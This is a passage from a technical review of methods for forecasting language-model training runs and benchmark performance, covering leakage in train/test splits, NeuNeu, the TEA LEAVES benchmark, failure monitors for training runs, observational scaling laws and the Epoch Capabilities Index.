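For DCLM, OLMoE and Open-R1, removing the test sweeps left no runs from those projects. The higher errors in these groups therefore reflect both the loss of near-copies and the move to an unfamiliar project.

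This also helps explain why skill was higher with the whole project removed than with only the sweeps removed. For those three projects, both versions of the predictor had the same training runs, and their results differ only because repeated training doesn't give identical networks. When Zhao and colleagues averaged the two versions' errors for these projects, the skill was 0.37 with the sweeps removed and 0.39 with the project removed. The figure of 0.28 is partly bad luck, and 0.37 is a better estimate. The drop from 0.79 to 0.37 is still large, and means that the error rises, on average, from 21% to 63% of the error from repeating the last value.

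A much simpler method provides further evidence of leakage. Zhao and colleagues took the five training runs whose early curves were most similar to the test run's and averaged their later results. This method used none of the settings, yet it reached a skill of 0.85, higher than NCPL, when other runs from the same sweep were available. Its skill fell to 0.57 when the sweep was removed and to 0.38 when the project was removed. Since this method beat NCPL with the sweep available, a high score on that test is poor evidence that a predictor has learned how the settings affect the outcome.

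### The released model on unfamiliar runs

The NCPL model that Zhang and colleagues released, *NCPL-intermediate*, cannot mark a required value as missing, so it could score only 16 of the 300 test runs. The training details on its model card match the version that predicts whole loss curves, so this did not test the final-loss model.

All 16 runs come from DCLM, a project that the released model had never trained on. The model's error was 48% of the error of repeating the last observed value. A curve fitter called LC-PFN reached 23%, but it was given the first fifth of each curve, while the released model was given only the configuration. The released model's result is respectable for a new project, but DCLM also produced the web text that makes up most of the training data in the Marin runs, so a project with quite different data could be harder to predict.

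### Choosing what to hold out

No single split is right for every forecast. *Model validation in machine learning* recommends choosing the split to match the intended prediction, which for training runs could mean:

| What the forecaster wants to predict | What to keep out of the training data |
|---|---|
| An untried setting in a sweep that is already under way | The test run and its lineage |
| A new sweep in a familiar project | All sweep families with a test run |
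| A run in a new project | All runs from the test run's project |
| A larger model in a familiar project | All runs above a size limit |

In the first case, the forecaster needs to interpolate, so 0.79 is the relevant score. The forecaster still has to keep each lineage together. A team planning a larger model in a new project should combine the last two rows, which neither Zhang and colleagues nor Zhao and colleagues did for NCPL.

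Removing sweep families doesn't remove every link to the test runs. Zhao and colleagues used this rule to build a pool of 918 runs for another predictor, and later found that 462 of them were linked to a test run through a broader network of families and alternative names. These looser links may not matter much. When they removed a coarser grouping of Marin's sweeps, the skill of the method that copies similar curves fell only from 0.57 to 0.55.

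### How many independent runs a pool contains

Related runs also make a pool less informative than its size suggests. Survey statisticians have a standard formula for the number of independent observations that would give an equally precise average:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of runs, m is the number of runs in each sweep, and ρ is the correlation between two runs from the same sweep. The formula assumes that m and ρ are the same for every sweep.

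Suppose a hypothetical pool has 3,000 runs in 60 sweeps of 50, and the forecast errors of runs in the same sweep have a correlation of 0.5. The effective sample size is 3,000 / (1 + 49 × 0.5), or about 118. If the forecast errors have a standard deviation of 0.02, treating the runs as independent gives a standard error of 0.0004 for the average forecast error. The correct value is 0.0018, about five times as large.

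Doubling every sweep from 50 to 100 runs would raise the effective sample size only from 118 to 119. Using the same number of additional runs for 60 new sweeps of 50 would raise the effective sample size to 235. To measure a predictor's average error, a collector should therefore look for new sweeps before adding runs to old ones.

The formula applies to averages over the pool. The correlation has the opposite effect when comparing two runs in the same sweep, because whatever they share cancels out when one loss is subtracted from the other. With a correlation of 0.5, the difference has half the variance it would have between two unrelated runs. A large sweep can therefore measure the effect of a learning rate very precisely for one model and dataset, but it adds little evidence about whether the effect occurs with others.

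The number of independent tests can also be much smaller than the number of test runs. Within the training range, the StepLaw test covers only five combinations of model size and data size. Any mistake in the baseline for one combination affects every test run in that group, so the error of 0.0097 is less certain than it would be if the runs were independent.

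## Forecasting the rest of a run from its first part

Once a run has started, a forecaster can use its first measurements as well as its configuration. These measurements show the run's actual performance and how fast it is improving, and they include the effects of settings that nobody recorded. But the early trend may not continue, because the learning rate may decay, a reward may level off, or the run may fail.

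### How NeuNeu works

NeuNeu, a neural network built by Hu and colleagues, forecasts benchmark accuracy rather than loss. It learns from finished runs how accuracy tends to develop. The usual method predicts the future loss and converts it to accuracy with an S-shaped (logistic) curve, but that shape doesn't suit every benchmark, since some scores level off early and others fall as training continues.

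The network's first input is the list of accuracies measured so far, with the amount of compute between them. Suppose a model's accuracy was 0.5, then 0.6 after one more unit of compute. To predict its accuracy after another five units, a forecaster enters 0.5, 1, 0.6, 5. Because the compute gaps are relative, forecasters can use the same network for small and large models.

The second input is the probability that the latest checkpoint gives to each of 256,000 tokens of web text. A model that is mediocre on every token can have the same average loss as one that is excellent on most tokens and terrible on a few. One part of NeuNeu compresses the probabilities into a short summary, which a transformer combines with the accuracy history. Hu and colleagues found that probabilities worked better than losses. They point out that a loss has no upper limit, and that converting losses to probabilities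 magnifies small changes in tokens the model already predicts well.

NeuNeu predicts five quantiles of the future accuracy: the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles. The 50th is the point forecast, and the range from the 10th to the 90th should contain the true value 80% of the time. Hu and colleagues obtain these quantiles by penalizing errors unequally during training. For the 90th percentile, a true accuracy 0.02 above the predicted value incurs a penalty of 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018, while one 0.02 below it incurs a penalty of only 0.002. Training therefore pushes this prediction high enough that only about one outcome in ten exceeds it.

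### What NeuNeu was tested on

All the training data comes from DataDecide, a suite of models trained on different datasets. Hu and colleagues used one seed for each combination of six model sizes (90 million to 1 billion parameters) and 24 datasets. Each run has accuracy curves for 66 benchmark tasks, which gives 9,504 curves, but from only 144 runs of a single project. To get more examples and make the network robust to missing data, they randomly dropped 40% of the measurements and merged the compute gaps around them.

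They tested NeuNeu on runs with a new seed and on runs trained on C4, which was not among the 24 datasets. They also tested it on two other model families, Pythia (up to 12 billion parameters) and OLMo-Hybrid-7B, which mixes attention with recurrent layers. In a further test, they left 13 of the 66 tasks out of training. The new-seed test is the easiest, because the training set contains a run with the same model size and dataset.

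NeuNeu predicted the accuracies in the last 80% of each test run from those in the first 20%. Its mean absolute error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for logistic scaling laws. The logistic laws' error was about four times as large on Pythia and OLMo-Hybrid as on new seeds, and NeuNeu's lead was widest on those two. NeuNeu's error on the 13 unseen tasks was slightly lower than when those tasks were included in its training.

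Each method had an advantage in this comparison. Hu and colleagues gave the logistic laws the true future loss, which a real forecaster wouldn't know, but not the run's own early accuracies. If a new model family scores five points higher than DataDecide models with the same loss, the predictions of a logistic law fitted to DataDecide will be five points too low throughout. NeuNeu is given the accuracies from the first fifth of the run, which show the difference.

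Switching from the logistic law to a version of NeuNeu that uses the accuracy history but not the token probabilities accounted for about 90% of the reduction in error. Adding the token probabilities accounted for the other 10%, while adding only their average didn't help. The individual probabilities lowered the error from 0.92 to 0.51 points on HellaSwag, which tests everyday reasoning, but only from 2.11 to 2.02 on MMLU.

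Hu and colleagues don't report the error of a forecast that repeats the last observed accuracy, so we can't convert their result into a skill score. Accuracy often changes little late in a run, so that forecast might have done well.

The uncertainty estimates were close to correct, with 77.6% of true accuracies falling inside the 80% range. NeuNeu also predicted which of two runs would finish with the higher accuracy in 76.6% of cases, compared with 63.7% for the logistic laws and 50% for guessing. These results are for multiple-choice and similar tasks. NeuNeu has not been tested on tasks where the model writes out an answer.

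### TEA LEAVES results by type of training

The TEA LEAVES benchmark covers more kinds of runs and tests many more forecasters. Its 682 runs consist of 150 each from pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, plus 232 from the Hugging Face community. For pretraining and fine-tuning, Zhao and colleagues summarize the first 20% of the curve as ten averages, each covering 2% of the planned budget. A language model receives these averages with the configuration, a description and code, and answers once, without training for the task.

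The best curve fitter in the comparison was LC-PFN, a network trained to continue artificial learning curves. Its only input is the numbers in the curve so far. The table gives skill scores, where 0 means the forecast is no better than repeating the last observed value. The training data for NCPL and NeuNeu included no runs from the same sweeps as the test runs.

| Forecaster | Pretraining | Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning | Community |
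|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| LC-PFN | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| NCPL, retrained | 0.43 | −0.04 | −0.05 | −0.17 |
| NeuNeu without token probabilities | 0.35 | 0.15 | | |

The NeuNeu row shows results for a version of the network that Zhao and colleagues had to train themselves, not the original. They trained it on 89 runs from another source to predict loss instead of accuracy.

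On pretraining runs, the best language models and LC-PFN were about equally accurate, and the confidence intervals for the differences include zero. Pretraining loss usually falls steeply and then slowly, so a program that models only the typical shape of learning curves can extend it well. On the quarter of pretraining and fine-tuning runs where LC-PFN was most accurate, the language models had 1.35 to 1.71 times its error. On the other three quarters, they had 24% to 47% less error than LC-PFN.

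Reward curves in reinforcement learning are harder to forecast. The noise in the first fifth of a run can be as large as the trend, so repeating the last value is a strong forecast. In 17 of the 150 runs, the logged value never changed after the first fifth, which makes the skill score undefined, so the table's scores cover the other 133. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched GPT-5.6 Sol on fine-tuning losses with 0.65 but scored −0.15 on reinforcement learning rewards, mostly because it kept predicting improvements that didn't happen.

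The language models might have seen some of these public runs in training, so Zhao and colleagues collected 129 runs created after 26 September 2026. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both had a skill of 0.74 on these runs, compared with 0.64 for LC-PFN, so their results don't depend on having memorized the outcomes. However, the new runs were mostly smooth pretraining losses. A simple method that combines decision trees, trained on the benchmark's training runs, scored 0.76. Even the best smooth curve fitted to each complete run reached only 0.90, because the rest of the variation is noise.

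### What the description and a longer view add

The text describing an experiment helped less than one might expect, and it helped most where the beginning of the curve was misleading. When learning-rate warmup covered at least half of the visible part of a pretraining run, the full context cut Claude Opus 5's error by about a third. The full context also raised the model's skill on reinforcement learning from 0.33 to 0.43.

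On fine-tuning, the same context lowered Claude Opus 5's skill by 0.19. Most of the drop came from Open-R1 runs, which make several passes over their training data. In one ten-pass run, the loss was 0.625 at the cutoff and 0.526 at the end. From the curve alone, Claude Opus 5 predicted a final loss of 0.535. Given the number of passes as well, it predicted 0.210, apparently on the assumption that the model would memorize the data. GPT-5.6 Sol's forecast fell by less, from 0.589 to 0.529, which was within 0.003 of the actual loss.

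The strongest language models needed only a short stretch of the curve. The table shows errors on 100 pretraining and fine-tuning runs as a share of the error from repeating the value at the 20% mark:

| Share of the run observed | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | LC-PFN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.32 | 1.57 | |
| 5% | 0.90 | 0.67 | 2.13 |
| 10% | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.82 |
| 20% | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| 50% | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

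Given the first 10% of a run, the language models predicted the rest about as accurately as LC-PFN did given the first 20%. Forecasts from the first 50% were better than those from the first 20% partly because there was less of the run left to predict.

When given none of the curve, the language models made poor forecasts, mainly because they got the level of the loss wrong. But in a separate test, GPT-5.6 Sol's predicted final values were in roughly the right order, with rank correlations of 0.61 to 0.82 within each source.

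### Choosing which runs to continue

A forecaster may care only about how runs rank, for example when deciding which runs in a sweep to stop. Zhao and colleagues replayed old sweeps, stopped most runs at the 20% mark, and continued those with the best forecasts. On ten pretraining sweeps from Marin and DCLM, they could continue only GPT-5.6 Sol's top choice and reach a final loss that was, on average, within 1% of the sweep's loss range of the best run. Someone who kept the current leaders instead had to continue a quarter of the runs in the Marin sweeps and half in the DCLM sweeps to do as well. Using the forecasts would have saved 33.5% of the training budget in the Marin sweeps and 42.6% in the DCLM sweeps.

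These savings are for the most favorable cases. When a quarter of the runs were continued, choosing them by forecast did better than keeping the current leaders in 26 cases, equally well in 366 and worse in 141, across all the sweeps and language models. The skill score is also a poor predictor of how well a model chooses runs. On the Marin sweeps, Claude Opus 5 had a higher skill score than GPT-5.6 Sol (0.80 compared with 0.75), but its top choices ended 19% of the range away from the best.

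### Showing the forecaster related runs

The clearest evidence that pooling helps comes from giving a language model past runs as examples. Zhao and colleagues built a database of 1,726 runs. For each of 125 pretraining and fine-tuning questions, they found the three runs with the most similar configurations, excluding runs from the question's own sweep family. They then added the complete curves of those three runs to GPT-5.6 Sol's prompt. They repeated this with random subsets of the database.

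| Runs added to the prompt | Change in error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Three nearest of 17 | −10% | −22% to +4% |
| Three nearest of 86 | −9% | −23% to +7% |
| Three nearest of 431 | −29% | −43% to −12% |
| Three nearest of 1,726 | −39% | −53% to −24% |
| Three random runs | −3% | −16% to +13% |

A larger database helps because it is more likely to contain a close match. The share of retrieved runs that came from the same project as the question rose from 20% in the smallest database to 93% in the full one. The 39% reduction is therefore mainly evidence about forecasting a new sweep in a project already in the database, and it doesn't show that Marin's runs would help much with a run from a project outside it.

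A smaller model that Zhao and colleagues trained to use retrieved runs shows this limit. Three related runs lowered its error by 20% on new sweeps from known sources, but raised it by 29% on runs from new sources. Random examples did help GPT-5.6 Luna, a weaker forecaster on these runs, cutting its error by 23%, perhaps by providing examples of a typical curve.

Related runs can also help forecasters that aren't language models. Zhao and colleagues gave the same three curves, with the numeric settings, to FT-PFN, a network similar to LC-PFN. Its skill was 0.82 with the related curves and 0.62 without them. GPT-5.6 Sol's skill with the curves was 0.80. GPT-5.6 Sol was better on pretraining, and FT-PFN was better on fine-tuning.

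Adding related runs also made between 11% and 16% of the individual forecasts more than twice as bad, depending on the setup. Requiring a minimum similarity didn't prevent this, and neither did listing how each retrieved run differed from the target. A forecaster who uses retrieval for one important run can't assume the average improvement will apply to it.

### When a larger pool makes forecasts worse

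A pool can also serve as training data for forecasters. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned two open language models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, to predict the rest of a curve from its beginning and the run's configuration. They called the resulting forecasters TEAREADER. On Marin fine-tuning runs, predicting raw losses gave an error of 0.087, while predicting each loss as a ratio to the last observed value reduced it to 0.035.

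With only 918 training runs, the 2B version already matched Claude Opus 5 on pretraining and fine-tuning. Zhao and colleagues then added more public runs. The scores below are averages over three training seeds:

| Runs in the pool | Reinforcement-learning runs among them | 9B, pretraining | 9B, fine-tuning | 9B, reinforcement learning | 2B, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 918 | 368 | 0.70 | 0.60 | −0.08 | −0.33 |
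| 2,641 | 368 | 0.71 | 0.53 | −0.29 | −0.49 |
| 3,002 | 724 | 0.68 | 0.59 | −0.32 | −0.25 |
| 8,727 | 724 | 0.71 | 0.68 | −0.64 | −0.27 |

On pretraining, the additional runs made almost no difference. On reinforcement learning, the 9B forecaster went from slightly more error than repeating the last value to 64% more. The 2B forecaster also did worse than repeating the last value with every pool, but its error didn't rise steadily as the pool grew.

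One possible reason is that the pool became less relevant. Reinforcement-learning runs make up 40% of the smallest pool and 8% of the largest. Training always used 8,000 examples, about one pass over the smallest pool. If it drew evenly from all runs, the largest pool would have supplied about a fifth as many reinforcement-learning examples. Removing Marin's runs from the training data improved forecasts for reinforcement learning, which fits this explanation. However, the 9B forecaster didn't improve when the pool grew from 2,641 to 3,002 runs, even though nearly all the added runs used reinforcement learning.

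A later version of TEAREADER shows that training on a large public pool can produce positive skill. It used 8,691 runs, including 1,349 from reinforcement learning, and trained on four times as many examples. Its skill was 0.22 on the reinforcement-learning runs of a new set, where LC-PFN scored −0.09 and the older recipe scored 0.05 to 0.12. For a smaller model trained on the same pool, increasing the number of examples from 8,000 to 32,000 raised this skill from 0.00 to 0.17. More training therefore seems to help, but Zhao and colleagues trained only one copy of each new version and didn't separately vary the share of reinforcement-learning runs.

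Chance may account for part of the decline. When Zhao and colleagues removed 22 pretraining runs with links to the test set and retrained the 2B forecasters, skill on reinforcement learning changed by as much as 0.36. None of the 22 runs is related to the reinforcement-learning test set, so much of this change probably came from the retraining. The 9B forecaster's decline of 0.56 is larger, but they didn't repeat the experiments behind it.

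Predicting a ratio could also be a problem for rewards, because a reward can start near zero. If it rises from 0.01 to 0.20, the correct ratio is 20, while a loss rarely changes by more than a factor of two after the 20% mark of a run. The published comparison of prediction formats tested fine-tuning losses, not rewards.

The reward log may lack the most important information, because a reward curve doesn't show how often the model succeeds when it gets several attempts. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to checkpoints from different stages of pretraining. Checkpoints that could solve more problems in at least one of k attempts before this training generally did better afterward.

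The weights may also help with forecasting. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) found that reinforcement learning changes the weights mostly along one stable direction, and used early checkpoints to extrapolate the improvement late in training. Neither study tested whether these measurements would improve a forecaster trained on a public pool. A collector would need the checkpoints to test this, because the measurements can't be reconstructed from a reward log.

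### Why community runs are harder to forecast

All the forecasters did much worse on community runs than on pretraining runs from large projects. Zhao and colleagues first checked whether poor documentation caused the gap. In one test they removed every field that identified the model, data or algorithm, and in another they added everything they could find in the model cards. Neither change altered the language models' average error by more than 4%.

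In the curated test sets, each average over 2% of the budget uses a median of 59 logged points, compared with 7 in the community set. If the noise in each point were independent, an average of 7 points would be about 2.9 times as noisy as an average of 59. The forecaster would then have a less accurate starting level and trend, and the later values it has to predict would also be noisier.

To measure this effect, Zhao and colleagues fitted the best smooth curve to each complete run. The remaining error is a floor, because no smooth forecast could be expected to do better. They then degraded the curated runs to resemble community runs:

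| Runs | Error floor, as a share of the error from repeating the last value |
|---|---|
| Curated runs | 0.090 |
| Curated runs, thinned to 7 points per average | 0.132 |
| Curated runs, thinned and with added noise | 0.214 |
| Community runs | 0.225 |

Thinning and noise together reproduce 95% of the gap on a logarithmic scale. Thinning alone reproduces about 42%, so sparse logging is a major cause but noisier measurements matter at least as much. The experiment concerns only the floor, not the forecasters' actual errors, which are much larger, since a skill of 0.31 means an error of 0.69 on the same scale.

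How much the models improve on repeating the last value also depends on the type of training. On the community's 140 fine-tuning and preference-tuning runs, the errors of GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash were 55% to 64% of the error from repeating the last value. On the 92 reinforcement-learning runs, their errors were about the same as that baseline's, at 96% to 104%. Many community reward curves stay flat after the first fifth of the run, and on these GPT-5.6 Sol's error was 1.91 times the baseline's.

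Runs by individuals were harder to forecast than runs by institutions. That difference disappeared after Zhao and colleagues divided each error by the run's floor. A pool drawn mostly from well-funded projects will therefore make forecasting look easier than it is for typical users, even with the same forecasting method.

### How much warning a failing run gives

The benchmark scores only runs that finished, but a forecaster may also want to know whether a run will fail. Zhao and colleagues selected 100 failing runs from their index, matched each with two healthy runs from the same source, and compared all three at the same point in training. The failures included sudden jumps in the loss, collapsing rewards, infinite or undefined values, and reinforcement-learning runs in which the model drifted too far from its starting point.

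In one test, a monitor received a stretch of log covering 10% of the budget and ending shortly before the failure. The score, AUROC, is the probability that the monitor rates a random failing run as riskier than a random healthy one, so guessing would give 0.5.

| Monitor | 2% of the budget before failure | 5% before | 10% before |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
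| Decision trees using curve statistics | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| LC-PFN | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.48 |

LC-PFN did no better than chance, probably because it was trained on curves that improve smoothly and then level off. For the language models, most of the warning came from the latest measurements. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna scored 0.53 to 0.56 when given only the first 10% of a run or only its configuration.

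The other test was closer to real use. Monitors checked each run at up to four points and could raise one alarm, with thresholds set to allow one false alarm for every five healthy runs. The decision trees caught 41% of the failures, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 29% for Claude Opus 5. A simple threshold on how far the model had drifted caught 51%, but the researchers had used that same measure to label 38 of the 100 failures, so this result is partly circular.

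The decision trees, the best of the other monitors, would still have done more harm than good on these runs. They saved an average of 20% of the budget per failing run by stopping it before it failed, but their false alarms cut off an average of 17% of the budget per healthy run. With 100 failing and 200 healthy runs, that saves the equivalent of 20 full runs and loses the equivalent of 34. If compute lost from a healthy run matters as much as compute saved on a failing one, stopping runs on these alarms helps only when more than about 46% of runs fail.

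## Benchmark scores of released models

Forecasters can see the loss curves of only a small share of the models people use. Many more models, including closed ones, have published benchmark scores. These scores show how performance has improved with compute so far, at much larger scales than the public training logs cover. But released models differ in data, architecture and post-training all at once, and their developers often knew which benchmarks the models would be tested on.

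### A few factors behind many benchmarks

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) used this pattern to compare model families without training any models. They put the scores of 77 pretrained models from 21 families in a table with a row for each model and a column for each of eight benchmarks.

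They then applied principal component analysis, a standard method that replaces many correlated columns with a few weighted sums. The first sum accounts for nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together for about 97%. The first is a weighted average of all the benchmarks, the second emphasizes mathematics and programming, and the third mainly reflects programming. Ruan and colleagues treat these sums as capability factors and fit two relationships:

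S = θ · log C + ν

logit(Y) = β · S + α

S is a model's capability, C is its training compute, and Y is the task score the forecaster wants to predict, between 0 and 1. The logit, ln(Y/(1 − Y)), turns a sigmoid curve into a straight line. Each model family has its own θ and ν, which describe how efficiently it converts compute into capability. All families share β and α.

Here is an invented example with two families and three benchmarks. Principal component analysis of these scores gives weights of about 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3, which produce the last column.

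| Model | Compute (FLOPs) | Knowledge | Reasoning | Programming | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, small | 10²² | 36 | 30 | 12 | 48 |
| A, medium | 10²³ | 51 | 43 | 19 | 69 |
| A, large | 10²⁴ | 64 | 58 | 26 | 90 |
| B, small | 10²² | 31 | 26 | 9 | 41 |
| B, medium | 10²³ | 45 | 40 | 16 | 62 |
| B, large | 10²⁴ | 60 | 54 | 21 | 83 |

In both families, ten times the compute adds 21 points of capability, but B is 7 points behind A at the same compute. B therefore needs 10^(7/21), or about 2.2, times as much compute to match A. B's largest model is as capable as an A model trained with 4.6 × 10²³ FLOPs. Ruan and colleagues use this method to convert every model's capability into the compute a Llama 2 model would need to match it.

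For real model families with consistent training recipes, the first factor rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute (R² above 0.9). The high R² is weaker evidence of a linear relationship than it sounds, because most open families have only three to five sizes, and almost any steady improvement looks close to linear over so few points.

The forecasts for new tasks are better evidence. Ruan and colleagues fitted formulas to 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B (8.4 × 10²² FLOPs), then predicted the scores of 30 larger models on four tasks where ability had seemed to appear suddenly at large scale. Capability factors predicted these scores much more accurately than compute did. They also published their formulas in advance, in May 2024, and the forecasts held up well on 20 models collected by September, including Llama 3.1 405B.

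They also used the results of weaker models to predict how well GPT-4 would perform as an agent, carrying out tasks over many steps. But the held-out set contained only GPT-4 for one agent benchmark, and only GPT-4 and Claude 2 for the other.

The method predicts one score from a model's other scores, so the model must already exist. To plan a new run, a forecaster would also need the family's θ and ν, which are unknown until the family has several models. Ruan and colleagues recommend the method mainly for studying post-training and prompting techniques, not for choosing pretraining settings.

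### The top scores at each level of compute

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimate how high a benchmark score a team could reach with a fixed compute budget. They use a curve, which they call a capability boundary, that relates the compute used to pretrain a base model to the 98th percentile of scores after post-training.

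They used a percentile rather than the maximum because the maximum tends to rise when more people try, even if methods don't improve, and a single strange result can distort it. For example, one fine-tuned version of Llama 3.2 1B, with "Benchmaxx" in its name, scored 83% on the reasoning benchmark BBH, while the next-best model built on the same base scored 36%.

The boundary is an S-shaped curve:

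q(z) = y₀ + L / (1 + e^(−(a + bz)))

Here z is the base-10 logarithm of pretraining compute, y₀ is the lowest level of the curve and L is the height of its rise. The constants a and b set the curve's position and steepness, and b can't be negative, so the curve never falls. Zhang, Jin and colleagues fit the curve with the same kind of unequal penalty that NeuNeu uses for its quantiles. The penalty is 49 times as large for a model above the curve as for one equally far below it.

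The data include about 5,000 models with existing scores, mostly from the Open LLM Leaderboard, where Hugging Face ran the same tests on thousands of open models until March 2025. Zhang, Jin and colleagues ran these tests on about 2,000 more open models, released between April 2024 and March 2026, and published the results as Proteus-2k. Their paper also gives the number as 2,400, and its breakdown by base model adds up to 1,346, so users need to count the records to know the dataset's size.

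| Benchmark | What it tests | Boundary at 10²⁴ FLOPs | Change over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following precise instructions | 82.8% | Some early drift |
| BBH | Varied reasoning tasks | 70.0% | Stable |
| MATH Level 5 | Difficult competition mathematics | 53.9% | Kept rising |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42.4% | Stable |
| MuSR | Multistep reasoning | 53.5% | Stable |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge of many subjects | 56.3% | Stable |

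To test stability, the team grouped the leaderboard models into four periods. The first ended in June 2024, and each of the others lasted three months. They fitted a curve to one period's models and checked what share of the next period's models scored at or below it. On the four stable benchmarks, this share stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%.

That standard is fairly loose. If the share falls to 96%, twice as many models exceed the curve as intended. The share also can't rise above 100%, so a curve that is much too high still has an error of only 2 points. Zhang, Jin and colleagues therefore also report the average penalty on the later models. It was 21% lower for the S-shaped curve than for a flat line that ignored compute, so including compute helped, but much of the forecast came from the previous period's top scores.

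They tested only compute levels that appeared in both periods, so the results don't show how well the curve extrapolates to larger models. They also forecast only one period ahead. Proteus-2k allows a longer test. The leaderboard curves stayed above almost all the newer models except on MATH Level 5, though curves that were too high would also pass this test.

In the newer data, the boundary on MATH Level 5 rose mainly at high compute. In a separate fit that used model size and release date, the estimated boundary for a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 3% at the earliest date to 94% at the latest on MATH Level 5, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. An old curve can therefore be badly wrong for an ability that post-training is improving quickly, even if the compute estimate is perfect.

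Zhang, Jin and colleagues also compared post-trained models with the original pretrained ones. The pretrained models scored close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro but far below it on MATH Level 5 and IFEval. Their scores also fell more often as compute increased. The boundary is therefore better than raw pretrained scores for estimating how well a base model could perform if someone invests in post-training it.

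A collector can update such a curve without testing every new model. Zhang, Jin and colleagues used an algorithm to choose informative models across the range of compute, and recovered nearly the same curves with about 20% of the full evaluation budget, or 5% on GPQA and MuSR.

### Many fine-tuned copies of a few base models

The boundary describes models that people chose to build and test. Hobbyists fine-tune popular base models, often to improve leaderboard scores, and people train far more models at some compute levels than at others. For Proteus-2k, the team chose mostly models with many likes on Hugging Face. If an unusual recipe reaches higher scores but few people use it, the true limit lies above the curve.

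The curve is also hard for a single project to beat. If a team's model were a random draw from the models at that compute level, it would have a 2% chance of beating the curve, and the team would need about 35 independent attempts for an even chance of beating it at least once. A skilled team would have better odds, but how much better can't be estimated from the data, which don't include the number of attempts that preceded each release.

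Most of the variation in the data comes from post-training, because so many of the models are versions of the same few base models. In the first period, ten base models had at least ten versions each, for a total of 436. Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B account for 299 of these. Over all four periods, Llama 3 8B has 633 versions.

All 633 versions of Llama 3 8B have the same pretraining compute because they come from one pretraining run. If Meta's data was unusually good, all of their scores are higher, and the increase appears in the curve as an effect of compute. A thousand more versions would give a more precise estimate of what people can make from Llama 3 8B, but almost no information about what another pretraining run with the same compute would produce. The effective sample size for the effect of compute is therefore closer to the number of base models than to the number of scores.

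Reused base models also make the test over time easier. Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B appear in all four periods, so the test is partly whether new fine-tuned versions score about as well as earlier versions of the same model. Proteus-2k provides a harder test because Zhang, Jin and colleagues separated models built on new bases, such as Qwen3 and Gemma 3, from those built on old ones. The leaderboard curves bounded both groups well, apart from several outliers on MATH Level 5.

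### Joining different tests on one scale

A table like that of Ruan and colleagues needs scores for nearly every model on every benchmark. Over several years this becomes impossible, because old benchmarks become too easy and developers stop reporting them. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI trends, addresses this with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

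The index uses item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who took different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Epoch AI jointly estimates a capability for each model and a difficulty and slope for each benchmark. A model should score 50% on a benchmark when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Scores from models tested on both old and new benchmarks show how much harder the new ones are.

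The WeirdML and ARC-AGI benchmarks both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. If one model scores 59% on WeirdML and another scores 72% on ARC-AGI, both results imply a capability of about 150, although the models have no test in common. A scoring error matters more when the slope is lower. Near 50%, a difference of 3 percentage points caused by evaluation settings changes the implied capability by 1.5 points on WeirdML but by only 0.6 on ARC-AGI.

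Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, since scores near either extreme provide little information. It fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. The fit doesn't use compute, release date or developer. Every new result can shift the other models' values slightly, so a forecaster should save the version of the data behind each forecast.

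Because developers may report only flattering scores, Epoch AI also uses its own evaluations and independently run leaderboards. These sources don't correct for developers tuning their models to particular benchmarks. Epoch AI cites some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively, which would make the gap between open and closed models look smaller than it is.

A single number also hides differences between skills. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* notes that some benchmarks are trivial for humans but hard for AI models, so no single order of difficulty applies to both. It uses four skill axes instead of one. A single index is more defensible for comparing AI models with each other, but a model that excels in one specialized field can still get a low value.

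### Forecasts from the index

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, uses the capability estimates to forecast how capable future models will be, measure algorithmic progress and detect sudden accelerations. The simplest forecast extends a line through the models that set a record when they came out.

Using data from September 2026, Epoch AI found that the record had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Among non-reasoning models, including those released before that date, it had risen by 6 points a year. Epoch AI's earlier *Frontier AI Capabilities Accelerated* dated the acceleration to April 2024 and estimated a rise of about 8 points a year before it and 15 after. Both analyses show a large acceleration, but its size and date depend on how the analyst divides the models.

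The September line gives a value of about 170 for the start of 2027, with a 90% prediction interval from about 166 to 176. The line is fitted only to record-setting models, so months without a new record have no effect on it. When Epoch AI took its data, the record had stood at 162.5 since June, while the line had risen to about 165.

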